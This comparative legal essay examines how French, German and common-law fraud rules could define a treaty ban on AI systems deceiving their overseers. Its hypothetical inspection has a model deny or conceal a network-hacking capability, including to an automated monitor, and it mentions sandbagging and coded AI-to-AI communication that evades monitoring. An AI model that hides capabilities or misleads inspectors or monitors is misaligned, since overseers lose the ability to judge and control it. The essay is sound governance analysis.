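# French, German and common-law fraud as models for an international ban on AI deception

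## What a treaty ban on AI deception would have to define

A treaty ban on artificial intelligence (AI) deception would commit states to stopping AI systems from misleading their overseers, meaning the developers, outside inspectors and government regulators who check a system and decide what it may do. As of early December 2026, no such treaty exists, and no treaty in force defines this kind of deception. National legal systems have defined fraud for centuries, but their definitions differ on points as basic as whether a person can commit fraud by keeping quiet. If diplomats wrote only that AI systems must not deceive their overseers, each country's courts would define deception according to their own legal tradition.

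### Red lines for AI

The idea of a ban comes out of a wider campaign for AI "red lines". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines these as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on certain AI behaviours and uses". Some red lines restrict what people may do with a system. For example, nobody may direct it to impersonate a real person, even if the system could do it well. Others restrict how developers may design the system, such as a rule that it must never claim to be human, even if a user tells it to.

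Fraud law is an awkward model for a ban on deceiving overseers. Legislators and judges designed it for people who lie to other people, usually about money, and it works mostly after the event, through a lawsuit or a prosecution. A ban on deceiving overseers restricts behaviour, and behavioural red lines, as the essay describes them, work beforehand. The developer has to show that a system will stay within the line before anyone deploys it, much as the operator of a nuclear plant has to demonstrate a very low probability of failure before switching it on.

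That only works if testers can tell when a system has crossed the line. The essay recommends identifying clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication is a fairly easy target, because copying a system without human approval involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder, because it is unclear whether it includes a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task. Deception looks closer to power-seeking. Whether an answer deceives can depend on what the overseer asked, what the overseer came to believe and, on some definitions, what the system in some sense "knew". The essay says that developers of many current language-model systems probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given red line, in part because the systems' inner workings are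 so opaque. A definition that depended on a model's inner state would add to that difficulty.

The best-known appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched on 22 September 2025 with the backing of more than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organisations. Its signatories want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Call cites deceptive behaviour by advanced AI systems as one reason for urgency but does not define deception. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety made a more specific proposal for a red line against systems that mislead their designers or regulators.

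The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a closed session at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London on 4 December 2025, in which 76 experts from 16 countries discussed what AI should never be permitted to do. The risks they considered unacceptable included deceptive behaviour in pursuit of hidden objectives, such as "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. However, the prohibitions they went on to discuss under the heading of lost control covered self-modification, access to money and computing infrastructure, and coded communication between AI systems. The ban on coded communication comes closest to a ban on deception because it is meant to stop models from evading monitoring, but it would not cover a model that lies to an inspector in plain English.

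In the related area of user manipulation, participants also struggled to settle what should count as "material" and how anyone would prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. Both problems are familiar from fraud law, where courts have long had to decide which lies matter enough to have legal consequences and whether the lie or something else caused the damage.

### Where negotiations stand in late 2026

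According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the high-level week of the 2026 United Nations General Assembly, up from three in 2017. So far, however, governments have produced only declarations.

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September. They want mandatory testing of the most capable ("frontier") models before deployment, and they want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The signatories come from civil-law countries such as Germany and Spain and common-law countries such as Australia, Ireland and Singapore, so any resulting common standard would have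 to make sense to lawyers from both traditions.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the first list of signatories, with six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, and by 23 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, was speaking of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The text also varies slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas where participants saw an urgent need for results, while the Canadian version omits the word.

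Developers who sign the Paris Call commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but the declaration does not mention deception by the models themselves. If a model successfully concealed a capability from its own developer, the developer would give the regulator an incomplete picture in good faith and would arguably have kept its promise. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The United States took part in the discussions through its Treasury secretary, but neither it nor China, Google or Meta had signed by 10 November.

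The United Nations has the widest membership but, for now, the least text. On 23 November, at the close of a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, allAfrica (2026) reported. Guterres wants states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold them to that timetable.

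Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails, including that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in, and that developers are open about what they know of the risks. The announcement never uses the word deception, but a model that misled its overseers would directly defeat the first of these guardrails. The government has put this international effort ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain will need both the United States and China on board. China has at least signalled support publicly,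 as Euronews reported on 8 December in *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026).

Backing a framework commits a state to much less than accepting a binding prohibition does. States have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and on 21 November 2026 they reached only a softened agreement to continue the talks for two more years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Global Call's deadline will almost certainly pass without the agreement its signatories wanted.

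Many people at the Athens Roundtable had expected this and thought it more practical to harmonise rules step by step, for instance through model laws that each country adapts, than to wait for an ambitious treaty. That approach needs an agreed definition of deception as much as a treaty does, because a model law would harmonise little if every legislature adapted its key term to its own idea of fraud.

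### Legal families, elements and remedies

In civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, the main rules are in codes enacted by a legislature, and judges start from the wording of the relevant article. In common-law systems, such as those of England, Australia and most of the United States, judges developed many of the basic rules case by case, and earlier decisions bind later courts. The systems overlap, since French and German courts pay close attention to precedent and common-law countries have passed many statutes on fraud. The difference still affects how a treaty term would be interpreted, because a German lawyer would look for the nearest code provision and an English lawyer would probably look to earlier cases.

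"Civil law" also has an unrelated meaning, the law that governs disputes between private parties, as opposed to criminal law. "Private law" is a safer name for this, and the distinction is essential for comparing rules on fraud.

In private law the deceived person sues for a remedy, such as compensation or cancellation of a contract, while in criminal law the state prosecutes and seeks punishment. Because a conviction can lead to imprisonment, criminal courts generally demand stronger proof and read the definition of an offence more narrowly. In both, a rule is made up of conditions called elements, and it applies only if every element is proved, however dishonest the conduct looks.

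The French and German concepts that come to mind first in a comparison, *dol* and *Betrug*, belong to different branches of law. *Dol*, the French private-law concept of fraud, protects a person's freedom to decide whether to enter a contract by letting a deceived party have it annulled. *Betrug*, the German crime of fraud under section 263 of the Criminal Code, protects people's assets. If the French rule seems more generous to victims, much of the difference comes from comparing a remedy with a punishment, so it is weak evidence that France takes deception more seriously. It is fairer to compare *dol* with Germany's private-law rule on contracts made through deception, and *Betrug* with the French crime of fraud, *escroquerie*.

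Neither branch of fraud law was designed for safety inspections. A regulator who examines a model is not usually buying anything from the developer, so there may be no contract to annul, and the regulator stands to lose a sound basis for a decision rather than property. A treaty could provide for several consequences of deception: refusal of permission to release the model, a fine, a duty to retrain it, or prosecution of the people responsible. The choice affects how strict the definition has to be, because a regulator can reasonably delay a release on evidence that would not support a prison sentence.

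Treaties bind states, so a ban on AI deception would have to reach companies through domestic law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state must perform its treaties in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. In Britain a treaty changes nothing in domestic law until Parliament legislates. In France a ratified treaty ranks above ordinary statutes, but if it requires states to create an offence, the legislature still has to define the conduct and set the penalty before anyone can be prosecuted for it.

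Negotiators often write that each party "shall adopt" the measures it needs to prohibit the conduct described. They can define the elements of the wrong in the treaty, which gives uniformity but may seem foreign to some governments' law. Or they can name the wrong and let each state define it, which makes the treaty easier to sign, but the same conduct by a model could then be a violation in Berlin and lawful in London.

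### Five questions for any definition

The main disagreements between legal definitions of fraud, and the main difficulties in carrying them over to AI, come down to five questions.

1. **Does silence count?** A rule against false statements does not reach a model that never mentions what it can do. A rule against all silence would be absurd, since no system can volunteer every fact about itself. One middle course is to prohibit only deliberate silence, the intentional withholding of information known to be decisive for the other side.

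2. **Must someone be fooled?** A result-based definition is met only if the deception succeeds, by causing a false belief, a decision or a loss. A conduct-based definition is met by the false statement or concealment itself. Under a result-based definition, a sharp inspector can turn a violation into a non-event.

3. **Must loss follow?** Plenty of fraud rules exist to protect property. An inspector who wrongly clears a dangerous model may not lose a cent, and neither may anyone else until the model does some damage.

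4. **What must the deceiver know?** The speaker's knowledge is what usually separates a lie from a mistake. Language models make false statements, including statements about themselves, for many reasons, and some of these are ordinary error. A treaty that ignored the difference would prohibit every wrong answer. One that insisted on human-like intent might never apply. A functional definition tries to avoid the problem by identifying deception from what a system does and causes, without requiring a human-like mental state.

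5. **Can a machine be the deceiver or the deceived?** Courts hold people and companies responsible, so a prohibition on something an AI system does needs a person or company to answer for it. Machines may also be on the receiving end. An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that checks an AI system without a human reading each output, and it is debatable whether such software can hold a false belief in any sense a court would accept.

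### The inspection example

A hypothetical safety inspection illustrates these differences. A developer wants to release a model with a dangerous capability, such as breaking into protected computer networks without human help. An inspector examines the model and decides whether to allow the release. In all four variants of the example, the capability is real and nobody loses money.

| Variant | What the model does | What happens on the other side |
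|---|---|---|
| A | Denies having the capability | The inspector believes the denial |
| B | Gives no information about the capability | The inspector never asks about it |
| C | Denies having the capability | The inspector is not fooled |
| D | Gives the false answer only to an automated monitor | No human reads the answer |

Variant A is the plainest case, and most people would readily call it deception, but it is not fraud under a rule that requires financial loss. The model produces the same output in C as in A, and only the inspector's reaction differs, so a rule that treats the two cases differently depends partly on how alert the inspector is. Variant B is hard to judge without knowing whether there was a duty to raise the subject and, if so, whether it applied to the developer or to the model's design. Variant D may be the most common in practice, because people cannot read everything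 a widely used model produces and have to leave much of the checking to software.

The word "denies" refers only to the model's output and implies nothing about its inner state. The example also does not specify what the developer knew. In variant A, the inspector would get the same false answer whether the developer trained the model to hide the capability, suspected it and chose not to look, or had no idea. A court applying a fraud rule would be unlikely to treat these three developers alike.

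## French law: fraud by lies and by deliberate silence

The French Civil Code expressly treats some silence as *dol*, the kind of fraud that lets a deceived party have a contract annulled. The word also appears in the French text of the Vienna Convention.

The present rules date from 2016, when the government rewrote French contract law by *ordonnance*, legislation that ministers adopt with Parliament's authorisation. Parliament ratified the reform in 2018 with some amendments. Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker (2016) translated the original version into English for the French Ministry of Justice as *French Civil Code 2016*.

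### The elements of *dol*

Under Article 1137, a party commits *dol* (fraud) by obtaining the other's consent through "scheming or lies". A lie is enough, even without forged papers or an accomplice to back it up. The article's second paragraph extends *dol* to intentionally hiding information that one party knows to be decisive for the other. French lawyers call this *réticence dolosive*, or deliberate silence.

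Both forms of *dol* require intention. A seller who gets a fact wrong by mistake does not commit *dol*, and neither does one who forgets to mention a fact. Silence is *dol* only if the seller knows the fact, knows that it matters to the buyer, and withholds it in order to mislead. The seller need not want to harm the buyer, as Denizot-Libreros notes in *Tendencias francesas en materia de dolo* (2014).

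The deception must also affect consent. Under article 1130, the victim has to show that without the fraud they would not have made the contract, or would have made it only on substantially different terms. Judges assess this for the particular person and circumstances, so a fact that would not matter to most buyers can still be decisive for another.

The phrase about different terms settled an old argument over whether a buyer who would still have bought, but for less, can have the sale annulled or can only claim damages. In June 2005 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal matters, decided a case about a company that had agreed to sell a high-rise building. The company hid the building's status under the safety rules for towers and the real cost of complying with them. It argued that the buyer would have bought anyway at a lower price, so damages were the proper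 remedy. The court upheld the annulment. Théron (2006), in *Le dol incident, source de nullité*, defends the result, arguing that a sale at a different price is a different contract, to which the buyer never agreed. A fraud that changes the terms only slightly still leads to damages alone.

An inspector's decision would fit this test quite well. An inspector who knew about a model's hacking ability might have limited the release to a few vetted users rather than refusing permission outright. Under the French approach, that difference would be enough to meet the test.

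*Dol* does not require financial loss. A deceived buyer who paid a fair price can still ask for annulment, because the rule protects the freedom to decide. Article 1138 also extends *dol* to fraud by the contracting party's representative, employee or accomplice.

### Careless victims and their remedies

French law protects victims of fraud more than people who simply make a mistake. Someone who misunderstands what they are buying cannot have the contract annulled if the error was inexcusable, for example because a few minutes of checking would have corrected it. Article 1139 removes this obstacle for victims of fraud, because an error caused by *dol* is always excusable. They can also have the contract annulled when their error concerns only the value of the thing or their private motive for contracting. An ordinary mistake about either is usually not enough.

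The word "always" comes from a ruling of February 2001. The buyer of a hotel and restaurant business discovered after the sale that the authorities had not issued the operating permits because the building did not meet safety standards. The appeal court thought the buyer should have checked. The Cour de cassation disagreed and held that deliberate silence always excuses the resulting error.

Supporters of the rule argue that the deceiver should bear the consequences because he acted on purpose, while the other party was merely careless. The French jurist Jacques Ghestin took this view, but another, Jean Mouly, saw a contradiction in applying the rule to silence. If the buyer could and should have found out about the permits, it is unclear why the seller had to mention them. Denizot-Libreros finds the absolute rule too blunt and prefers an academic reform proposal that would have protected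 only people who could not inform themselves or who had good reason to trust the other side. The drafters of the 2016 reform did not adopt that limit and kept the word "always".

This may be the most useful part of French law for a ban on AI deception. A developer that had hidden a dangerous capability could not defend itself by arguing that a competent inspector would have run one more test. Without such a rule, the two sides would argue over who was at fault whenever an inspection missed something, even though developers usually know their models far better than inspectors do.

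A successful claim leads to relative nullity, which only the party protected by the rule can invoke. The parties must then return what they received. The victim can also claim damages for any remaining loss, or keep the contract and claim only damages.

Annulling a contract for fraud punishes the deceiver as well as protecting the person deceived. The concept of fraud comes from Roman law, where *dolus* gave rise to a penal action. According to Martens (2012), in *Fraud*, a defendant who lost such a case also lost his honour as a citizen. Medieval lawyers gradually turned fraud into a defect of consent, but the idea of punishment never quite disappeared. Théron defends annulment partly because it deprives the deceiver of what he gained by being disloyal.

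### How silence became fraud

Article 1116 of the original Civil Code of 1804, which Criminocorpus reproduces in *Le code civil* (2024), allowed annulment where one party's *manœuvres* were such that the other would evidently not have contracted without them. It also required that fraud "must be proved" and barred courts from presuming it. The article did not mention silence, and because *manœuvres* suggests scheming or contrivance, a strict reading might have excluded even a simple lie.

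According to the usual history, judges widened the definition of fraud first to include lies and then, in the mid-twentieth century, silence. French textbooks generally date the change to a 1958 ruling and often cite a 1971 ruling as the point when silence became enough on its own. Martens adds that the silent party must have had a duty to disclose.

Denizot-Libreros considers this largely an illusion of hindsight. Nineteenth-century judges did repeat that silence alone was not fraud, but they readily found circumstances that made it so. In an 1874 case, a man sold a mare without telling the buyer about a defect he knew well, having already sold the same animal three times. On this account, modern judges also look closely at the circumstances, whatever general formula they use. The 1971 case even involved lies.

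Some scholars object that silence cannot cause an error in the way a lie does, because the buyer already holds the false belief and the seller merely leaves it uncorrected. Denizot-Libreros doubts that anyone can tell the two apart in practice, because people form beliefs gradually. The buyer of a sick horse might become mistaken on first seeing it, after examining it for ten minutes, or only when the seller says nothing about the illness. It would be just as hard to say when an inspector came to believe that a model was harmless, particularly after a week of reading the developer's reassuring but incomplete documents.

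The moral question is much older than the Code. Cicero imagined a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine, knowing that many more grain ships are about to arrive. If he keeps quiet, he can charge a famine price. In Cicero's account, the Stoic philosopher Diogenes tolerated some such conduct, while Antipater, also a Stoic, did not. French judges had to settle much the same question in a dispute over old photographs.

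### The Baldus photographs

In 1986 Mme Boucher sold fifty photographs by Édouard Baldus, a nineteenth-century French photographer, at public auction for 1,000 francs each. Three years later she tracked down the buyer and offered him more at the same price, which she had set herself. He bought thirty-five, then another fifty, for 85,000 francs in all.

He knew that the price was absurdly low because he had already resold some of the auction photographs for far more. After Mme Boucher learned that Baldus was very famous, she filed a criminal complaint for *escroquerie*, the French crime of fraud, but it ended without a trial. She then sued to have the 1989 sales annulled for *dol*.

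The Versailles appeal court agreed with her, holding that the buyer had breached the duty to contract in good faith by failing to tell her what the photographs were worth. The Cour de cassation's *n° 98-11.381* (2000) records that the Versailles court ordered him to pay 1,915,000 francs, after deducting the 85,000 she had already received. The appeal court had therefore valued the eighty-five photographs at 2 million francs, or roughly 23,500 each.

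On 3 May 2000 the Cour de cassation quashed the judgment and sent the case to another appeal court, in Amiens, holding in a single sentence that the buyer had no duty to inform the seller. Tony Weir's English translation of the ruling, *M. Colin v. Mme Boucher* (2000), comes with a note that commentators found it hard to reconcile with a decision of November 2000. In that case, another chamber of the same court found deliberate silence by a buyer of land who had not told the sellers how rich the subsoil was.

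One explanation is that the land case concerned a quality of the thing sold, while the photographs case concerned only its market price. The subsoil also affected the price, but indirectly. This works as a legal distinction, but it is unclear why a photographer's fame should be a matter of price rather than a quality of the photograph.

The court went further in January 2007. The buyer was an estate agent and property dealer, and the seller was a former farmer working as a labourer, whose wife was completely unable to work. The buyer and seller had already done two property deals together. The court held that even a professional buyer need not tell a seller what the property is worth. Mazeaud (2007), in *Réticence de l'acquéreur sur la valeur du bien vendu*, attacked the decision for allowing a professional to contract in bad faith with an amateur who had every reason to trust him. Mazeaud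 could just about understand the earlier ruling because Mme Boucher had named her own price, whereas the property dealer had taken an active part in setting the price.

### Does deliberate silence require a duty to speak?

The 2016 reform codified deliberate silence as fraud in article 1137 and created a general duty to inform in article 1112-1. A party who knows something of decisive importance to the other must disclose it if the other legitimately does not know it or relies on them. The duty covers only information with a direct and necessary link to the content of the contract or the status of the parties, and it excludes estimates of value.

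The paragraph on deliberate silence contained none of these limits. Since article 1139 also allows annulment for an induced error about value, the new text seemed to reverse the Baldus ruling. A buyer would have had no duty to reveal what the photographs were worth but might still have lost them for hiding their value.

The Ministry of Justice's 2015 draft tied deliberate silence to the duty to inform, but the final version dropped the link. The official report to the President of the Republic, *Rapport relatif à l'ordonnance n° 2016-131 du 10 février 2016* (2016), presents this as a choice to punish the intention to deceive. Someone who fails to inform out of negligence owes damages, while someone who keeps quiet in order to deceive can lose the contract.

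The law committee of the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, wanted the link restored. In its October 2017 report on the ratification bill, it argued that parties needed to know in advance what they had to disclose, and that it made little sense to annul a contract over information nobody had to give. It also doubted that judges could tell intentional concealment from merely staying silent. A buyer who keeps quiet about what he thinks a painting is worth always does so on purpose, whether or not he is trying to trick the seller.

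This argument is good for prices but weaker for hidden defects, where a seller's silence rarely has an innocent explanation. Houlié (2017) took the opposite position for that sort of reason in *Amendement no CL37*, which the law committee of the National Assembly adopted. On this view, a judge should be able to annul a contract once someone has intentionally hidden a fact that they know to be decisive, even without a prior legal duty to disclose it.

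The two houses eventually compromised. The Assembly kept fraud by silence separate from the duty to inform but added an exception for estimates of value. In 2018 the Sénat committee accepted this because it dealt with the main practical problem, though the committee still thought its own version more coherent. The deputy Lorho (2018) proposed deleting the exception in *Amendement no 6*, arguing that hiding an estimate of value could never be in good faith, but the Assembly never debated the proposal.

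*Loi no 2018-287 du 20 avril 2018* (2018) added a third paragraph to article 1137, which applies to contracts made from 1 October 2018. Under it, a party does not commit *dol* by failing to reveal its own estimate of the value of what the contract provides. *Amendement no 22* (Huyghe, Abad and colleagues, 2017) would have excluded all information bearing on the estimate of value. The adopted text protects only a party's own estimate, so a buyer who hides a fact that makes the thing valuable may still commit *dol*.

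Under article 1137 as now worded, deliberate silence can be fraud even without a duty to inform under article 1112-1. Parliament considered requiring such a duty and rejected it. The earlier case law is less clear, because the court decided Baldus solely on the ground that there was no duty to inform. A lawyer who wanted to read the condition back into article 1137 would probably start with that ruling.

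A treaty based on a duty to inform would specify what developers must disclose, but someone would have to write the list, and it might omit the capability that matters most next year. The French rule on deliberate silence would cover an unlisted capability, but only if someone could prove that the developer knew about it and meant to hide it. A treaty could combine the two by listing required disclosures and prohibiting developers from hiding anything else known to be decisive.

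An exception like the one from 2018 would need care, however, because an inspector may need to see a developer's own estimate of how dangerous its model is. People who are bargaining have a legitimate reason to keep their valuations private, but that reason should not apply to a safety inspection, which is not supposed to be a negotiation.

### Proving what a silent party intended

A person who alleges *dol* must prove it. For deliberate silence, the claimant must prove that the other party intentionally withheld decisive information. A claim for breach of the duty to inform is easier to prove. The claimant must show that the other party owed the information, and the other party must then prove that it gave that information.

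A victim who chooses the wrong claim can therefore lose a good case. *Le défaut d'information, une faute non dolosive* (Cartier-Frénois, 2011) discusses the sale of a pharmacy whose owner had promoted an employee to a regulated post without checking her diplomas. The owner did not tell the buyer this, and the buyer later sued for damages. In June 2011 the Cour de cassation rejected the claim because it rested only on *dol* and the owner had not intended to deceive. Cartier-Frénois thinks the buyer would probably have won by alleging ordinary fault, which does not require intent.

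French courts have not always required an intention to deceive. Cartier-Frénois cites rulings from 2003 and 2008 in which a failure to inform was enough, although most decisions, including ones from 2005, 2009 and 2011, did require that intention.

Few people leave written proof that they kept quiet in order to mislead, so judges often infer intention from the importance of the information left out. Denizot-Libreros describes a May 2013 case in which a bank had not told a borrower's guarantors important facts about the project's risks. The bank replied that the guarantors already understood those risks. If it believed that, it had no reason to think it was deceiving anyone, but the Cour de cassation still found deliberate silence.

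A ruling from February 2013 went further. The owner of a company sold all the shares and stayed on as an employee, then resigned seven months later. The company's value depended heavily on him, and the buyer successfully argued that he had hidden his plan to leave, though nobody could be sure he had such a plan when he signed. Denizot-Libreros complains that the court now expects one party to a contract to be a saint without asking the other to look after itself.

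The same inference would work reasonably well against an AI developer. If engineers had test results showing that a model could break into networks, and the company left them out of the inspection file, a judge could fairly conclude that it had meant to hide them. The inference works much less well for the model's own output. Even if a capability is vital to the inspector, a judge cannot tell from that whether the model omitted it because of a learned tendency to conceal or because nothing in the conversation brought it up.

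### The crime of *escroquerie*

French criminal law is much narrower. Under article 313-1 of the Criminal Code, a person commits *escroquerie* by deceiving someone in one of the listed ways: using a false name or status, abusing a real status, or using "fraudulent *manœuvres*". The deception must lead the victim to hand over money or property, provide a service, or agree to something that creates or cancels an obligation, and this must harm the victim or someone else. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €375,000.

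The article still uses the old word *manœuvres*, which criminal courts have interpreted fairly strictly. A bare lie, even a written one, is generally not enough. The liar has to add something that makes the lie more believable, such as a forged document, a staged scene or the support of a third person. A lie about one's name or status can be enough because the article lists it separately. Silence alone does not qualify.

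A developer who falsely told an inspector that a model was harmless would therefore probably not commit *escroquerie*, but one who backed up the claim with doctored test logs might. Even then, a prosecutor would have to explain what the inspector had handed over and who had suffered the detriment. French courts have sometimes accepted the victim's lack of free agreement as sufficient detriment, but the offence is still a poor fit for a safety decision.

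Article 441-6 of the same code comes closer. It punishes anyone who uses "any fraudulent means" to wrongly obtain a document granting an authorisation from a public authority. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. The offence requires no financial loss, but the authority must have issued the document, so a failed attempt could be prosecuted only under other rules, if at all.

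### *Dol* in the inspection example

Suppose for the moment that the inspector's approval were a contract and that the developer answered for what its model told the inspector.

In Variant A, the model denies the capability and the inspector believes it. This would be a clear case of *dol* if the developer knew the answer was false and meant the inspector to rely on it, because the lie caused an error without which the inspector would not have approved the release. It would not matter that nobody lost money or that the inspector could have discovered the truth with a simple test. If the developer honestly believed the denial, there would be no *dol*. The inspector might still be able to undo the approval for mistake, but only if the mistake was excusable.

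In variant B, the model doesn't mention the capability and the inspector never asks. Here French law goes further than a rule against false statements. A developer who knew about the capability, knew it would be decisive and kept it quiet to get the approval would commit *dol* by deliberate silence. The dispute over the duty to inform would matter little, because the capability is directly linked to what is being approved and an inspector normally relies on the developer for such facts. A developer who forgot to mention it might owe damages.

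Variant C falls outside *dol*. The model gives the same false answer, but the inspector does not believe it, so there is no error and no effect on consent. French law can still compensate a party who discovers the truth in time. In the *Rapport*'s example, someone negotiates for months, learns by chance of a decisive fact that the other side should have disclosed, and walks away. That person can recover the wasted costs. An inspector could perhaps recover the cost of a wasted week from the developer on similar grounds, but that would hardly deter a company with a model worth billions.

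The outcome in Variant D depends on whether a person or the software approves the release after the automated monitor receives the false answer. If a human official approves it because the monitor reported no problems, the lie has indirectly caused a human error, and a court could plausibly find *dol*. If the software approves it, no person has formed a false belief about the model. Article 1137 refers to obtaining the other party's consent, so a judge would have to decide whether a company or regulator consents through its software, and whether the software can be mistaken on its behalf.

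### An approval is not a contract

These answers assume that a public regulator makes a contract when it approves a model, which is a large assumption because the regulator is exercising a legal power. The Civil Code does extend the rules on contracts to unilateral acts, but only "as far as is appropriate", and a public authority's decisions generally fall under administrative law. French administrative law already has a similar remedy. The code governing relations between the public and the administration allows an authority to withdraw a decision at any time if someone obtained it by fraud. A treaty could provide for that result directly, without treating the approval as a contract.

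Relative nullity would also be awkward because only the deceived party can ask for it. That makes sense when the deceived party is a buyer who overpaid for a building. But if an inspector wrongly clears a dangerous model, most of the risk falls on other people. The inspector might be too embarrassed to reopen the matter, and nobody else could do so unless the treaty gave them that right.

A court that annuls a sale can order the buyer to return a photograph or pay what it is worth, but it cannot return a model to its developer once thousands of people have downloaded copies. By then, withdrawing the approval would be too late to prevent the harm that the inspection was meant to guard against.

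The relationship between the parties also differs. Buyers and sellers have opposing interests, and contract law leaves each of them to find out some facts for themselves. Martens points out that European legal systems require much fuller disclosure in contracts that depend on special trust, particularly insurance, where the customer knows far more about the risk than the insurer does. An AI inspector is in much the same position as an insurer, so the rules on what customers must tell their insurers may be a better model for a duty of disclosure than the rules on selling photographs.

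## German law: criminal fraud and the offences that drop its requirements

A French buyer who paid a fair price can still have a contract annulled for *dol* (deception). A German court would usually acquit the seller of *Betrug* (criminal fraud) under section 263 of the Criminal Code (StGB) on the same facts, because the buyer is no poorer. German legislators found this crime too narrow for lies to public authorities, investors and banks, so since 1976 they have added offences that punish a false statement whether or not anyone believes it or loses money. These offences are better models for a ban on deceiving inspectors.

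### The chain of elements in section 263

Section 263 applies to anyone who damages another person's assets by causing or maintaining an error about facts, with the aim of obtaining an unlawful financial benefit. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or ten in especially serious cases. *Prüfungsschema* (Kunovic, Wache and Degen, 2026), a teaching outline from the University of Freiburg, lists the elements in the order in which German lawyers check them. For a completed fraud, a deception must cause an error, the error must lead the deceived person to dispose of assets, and the disposition must cause a loss.

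The deception has to concern facts, meaning provable past or present events or conditions. Opinions and forecasts do not qualify by themselves, but they often imply a factual claim. Hefendehl (2024), in *Schutz des Vermögens (Teil 1)*, gives the example of the credit ratings behind the 2008 financial crisis, some of which the agencies issued although they knew better. A rating is an opinion about whether debtors will pay, but the agency also implies that it applied its method properly and used the data it had, and those are facts. A developer's statement that its model poses "low risk" would probably be treated the same way, since it implies that somebody ran the tests.

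A person can deceive without explicitly saying anything false. In the Hoyzer case, a gambler paid a football referee to fix matches and then bet on them with a state-run bookmaker without disclosing the arrangement. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest court for civil and criminal matters, held that anyone who places a bet implicitly declares that he has not rigged the match. Critics object that a bet is an anonymous, standardised transaction, so a bookmaker cannot infer such a declaration from it. The BGH (2014) also held that true statements can deceive, in a case about commercial offers that looked like bills.

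Pure silence counts as deception only if the silent person had a legal duty to protect the other's assets by speaking up. Such a duty can come from a statute, a contract or the person's own earlier dangerous conduct. Good faith can also create one, but only within a special relationship of trust. This rule is much narrower than the French rule on deliberate silence, which is why German lawyers argue so much about implied statements. A prosecutor who can show that the gambler implicitly declared something by betting does not have to prove a duty to speak.

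Bookmakers now require customers to confirm in their contracts that they have not manipulated the event, so a match-fixer has to tell an express lie. Inspectors could likewise make developers sign a statement that they have disclosed every dangerous capability they know of.

An induced error is a false belief that the deception causes or maintains. A vague, unexamined sense that everything is in order counts as an error, but not knowing a fact is not enough. Someone who has doubts can still be in error, so an inspector who was half suspicious of a developer's file but approved the model anyway could still count as deceived.

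The deceived person must then do, tolerate or omit something that directly reduces their own or someone else's assets. When the assets are someone else's, German lawyers call it triangular fraud. A standard example is a litigant who wins money from the other side by lying to the judge. In other triangular cases, under the prevailing view, the deceived person must already have belonged to the loser's "camp" and have been able to dispose of the assets, as a shop assistant can with the owner's stock.

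The deceiver must intend every step in this chain. Intent includes conditional intent, where someone recognises that a result is possible and accepts it. The aim of enrichment is stricter, because the deceiver must be seeking a benefit to which he has no right, and that benefit must correspond to the victim's loss. A sales representative who lies to a customer to earn commission is a difficult case, because the employer pays the commission but the customer bears the loss.

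### Calculating the loss

Courts measure loss by comparing the victim's assets before and after the disposition. Suppose a man pays €1,200 for wheel rims that the seller describes as originals but that are copies with a market value of €500.

- Before the sale he has €1,200 in cash.
- After the sale he has rims worth €500.
- His loss is €1,200 − €500 = €700.

The seller gave up rims worth €500 and received €1,200, so he gained the €700 that the buyer lost. The buyer's right to sue for his money back does not reduce this loss, because later compensation is not counted. If the seller had told the same lie but charged only €500, the buyer would have had no net loss and there would normally be no fraud.

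The example resembles a real case, BGH's *Betrug* (2012), a ruling on how to measure the loss when someone sells copied rims as originals. The court set aside a man's conviction on 20 counts of fraud and sent the case back for a new trial.

As an exception, a court can find a loss when something is worth its price in general but useless to the particular buyer, for example if the €500 rims do not fit his car and he cannot reasonably use them in any other way. It can also find a loss if the purchase forces him into other damaging transactions, or leaves him without the money he needs to pay his debts or live in a way that suits his circumstances.

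Fraud can also be complete as soon as the parties sign a contract, before any money changes hands. The court then compares the monetary value of the claim the victim acquired with that of the obligation he took on, as the BGH (2013) did in a case about the sale of a broadcasting site. This comparison becomes difficult when the loss lies in the future and may never happen.

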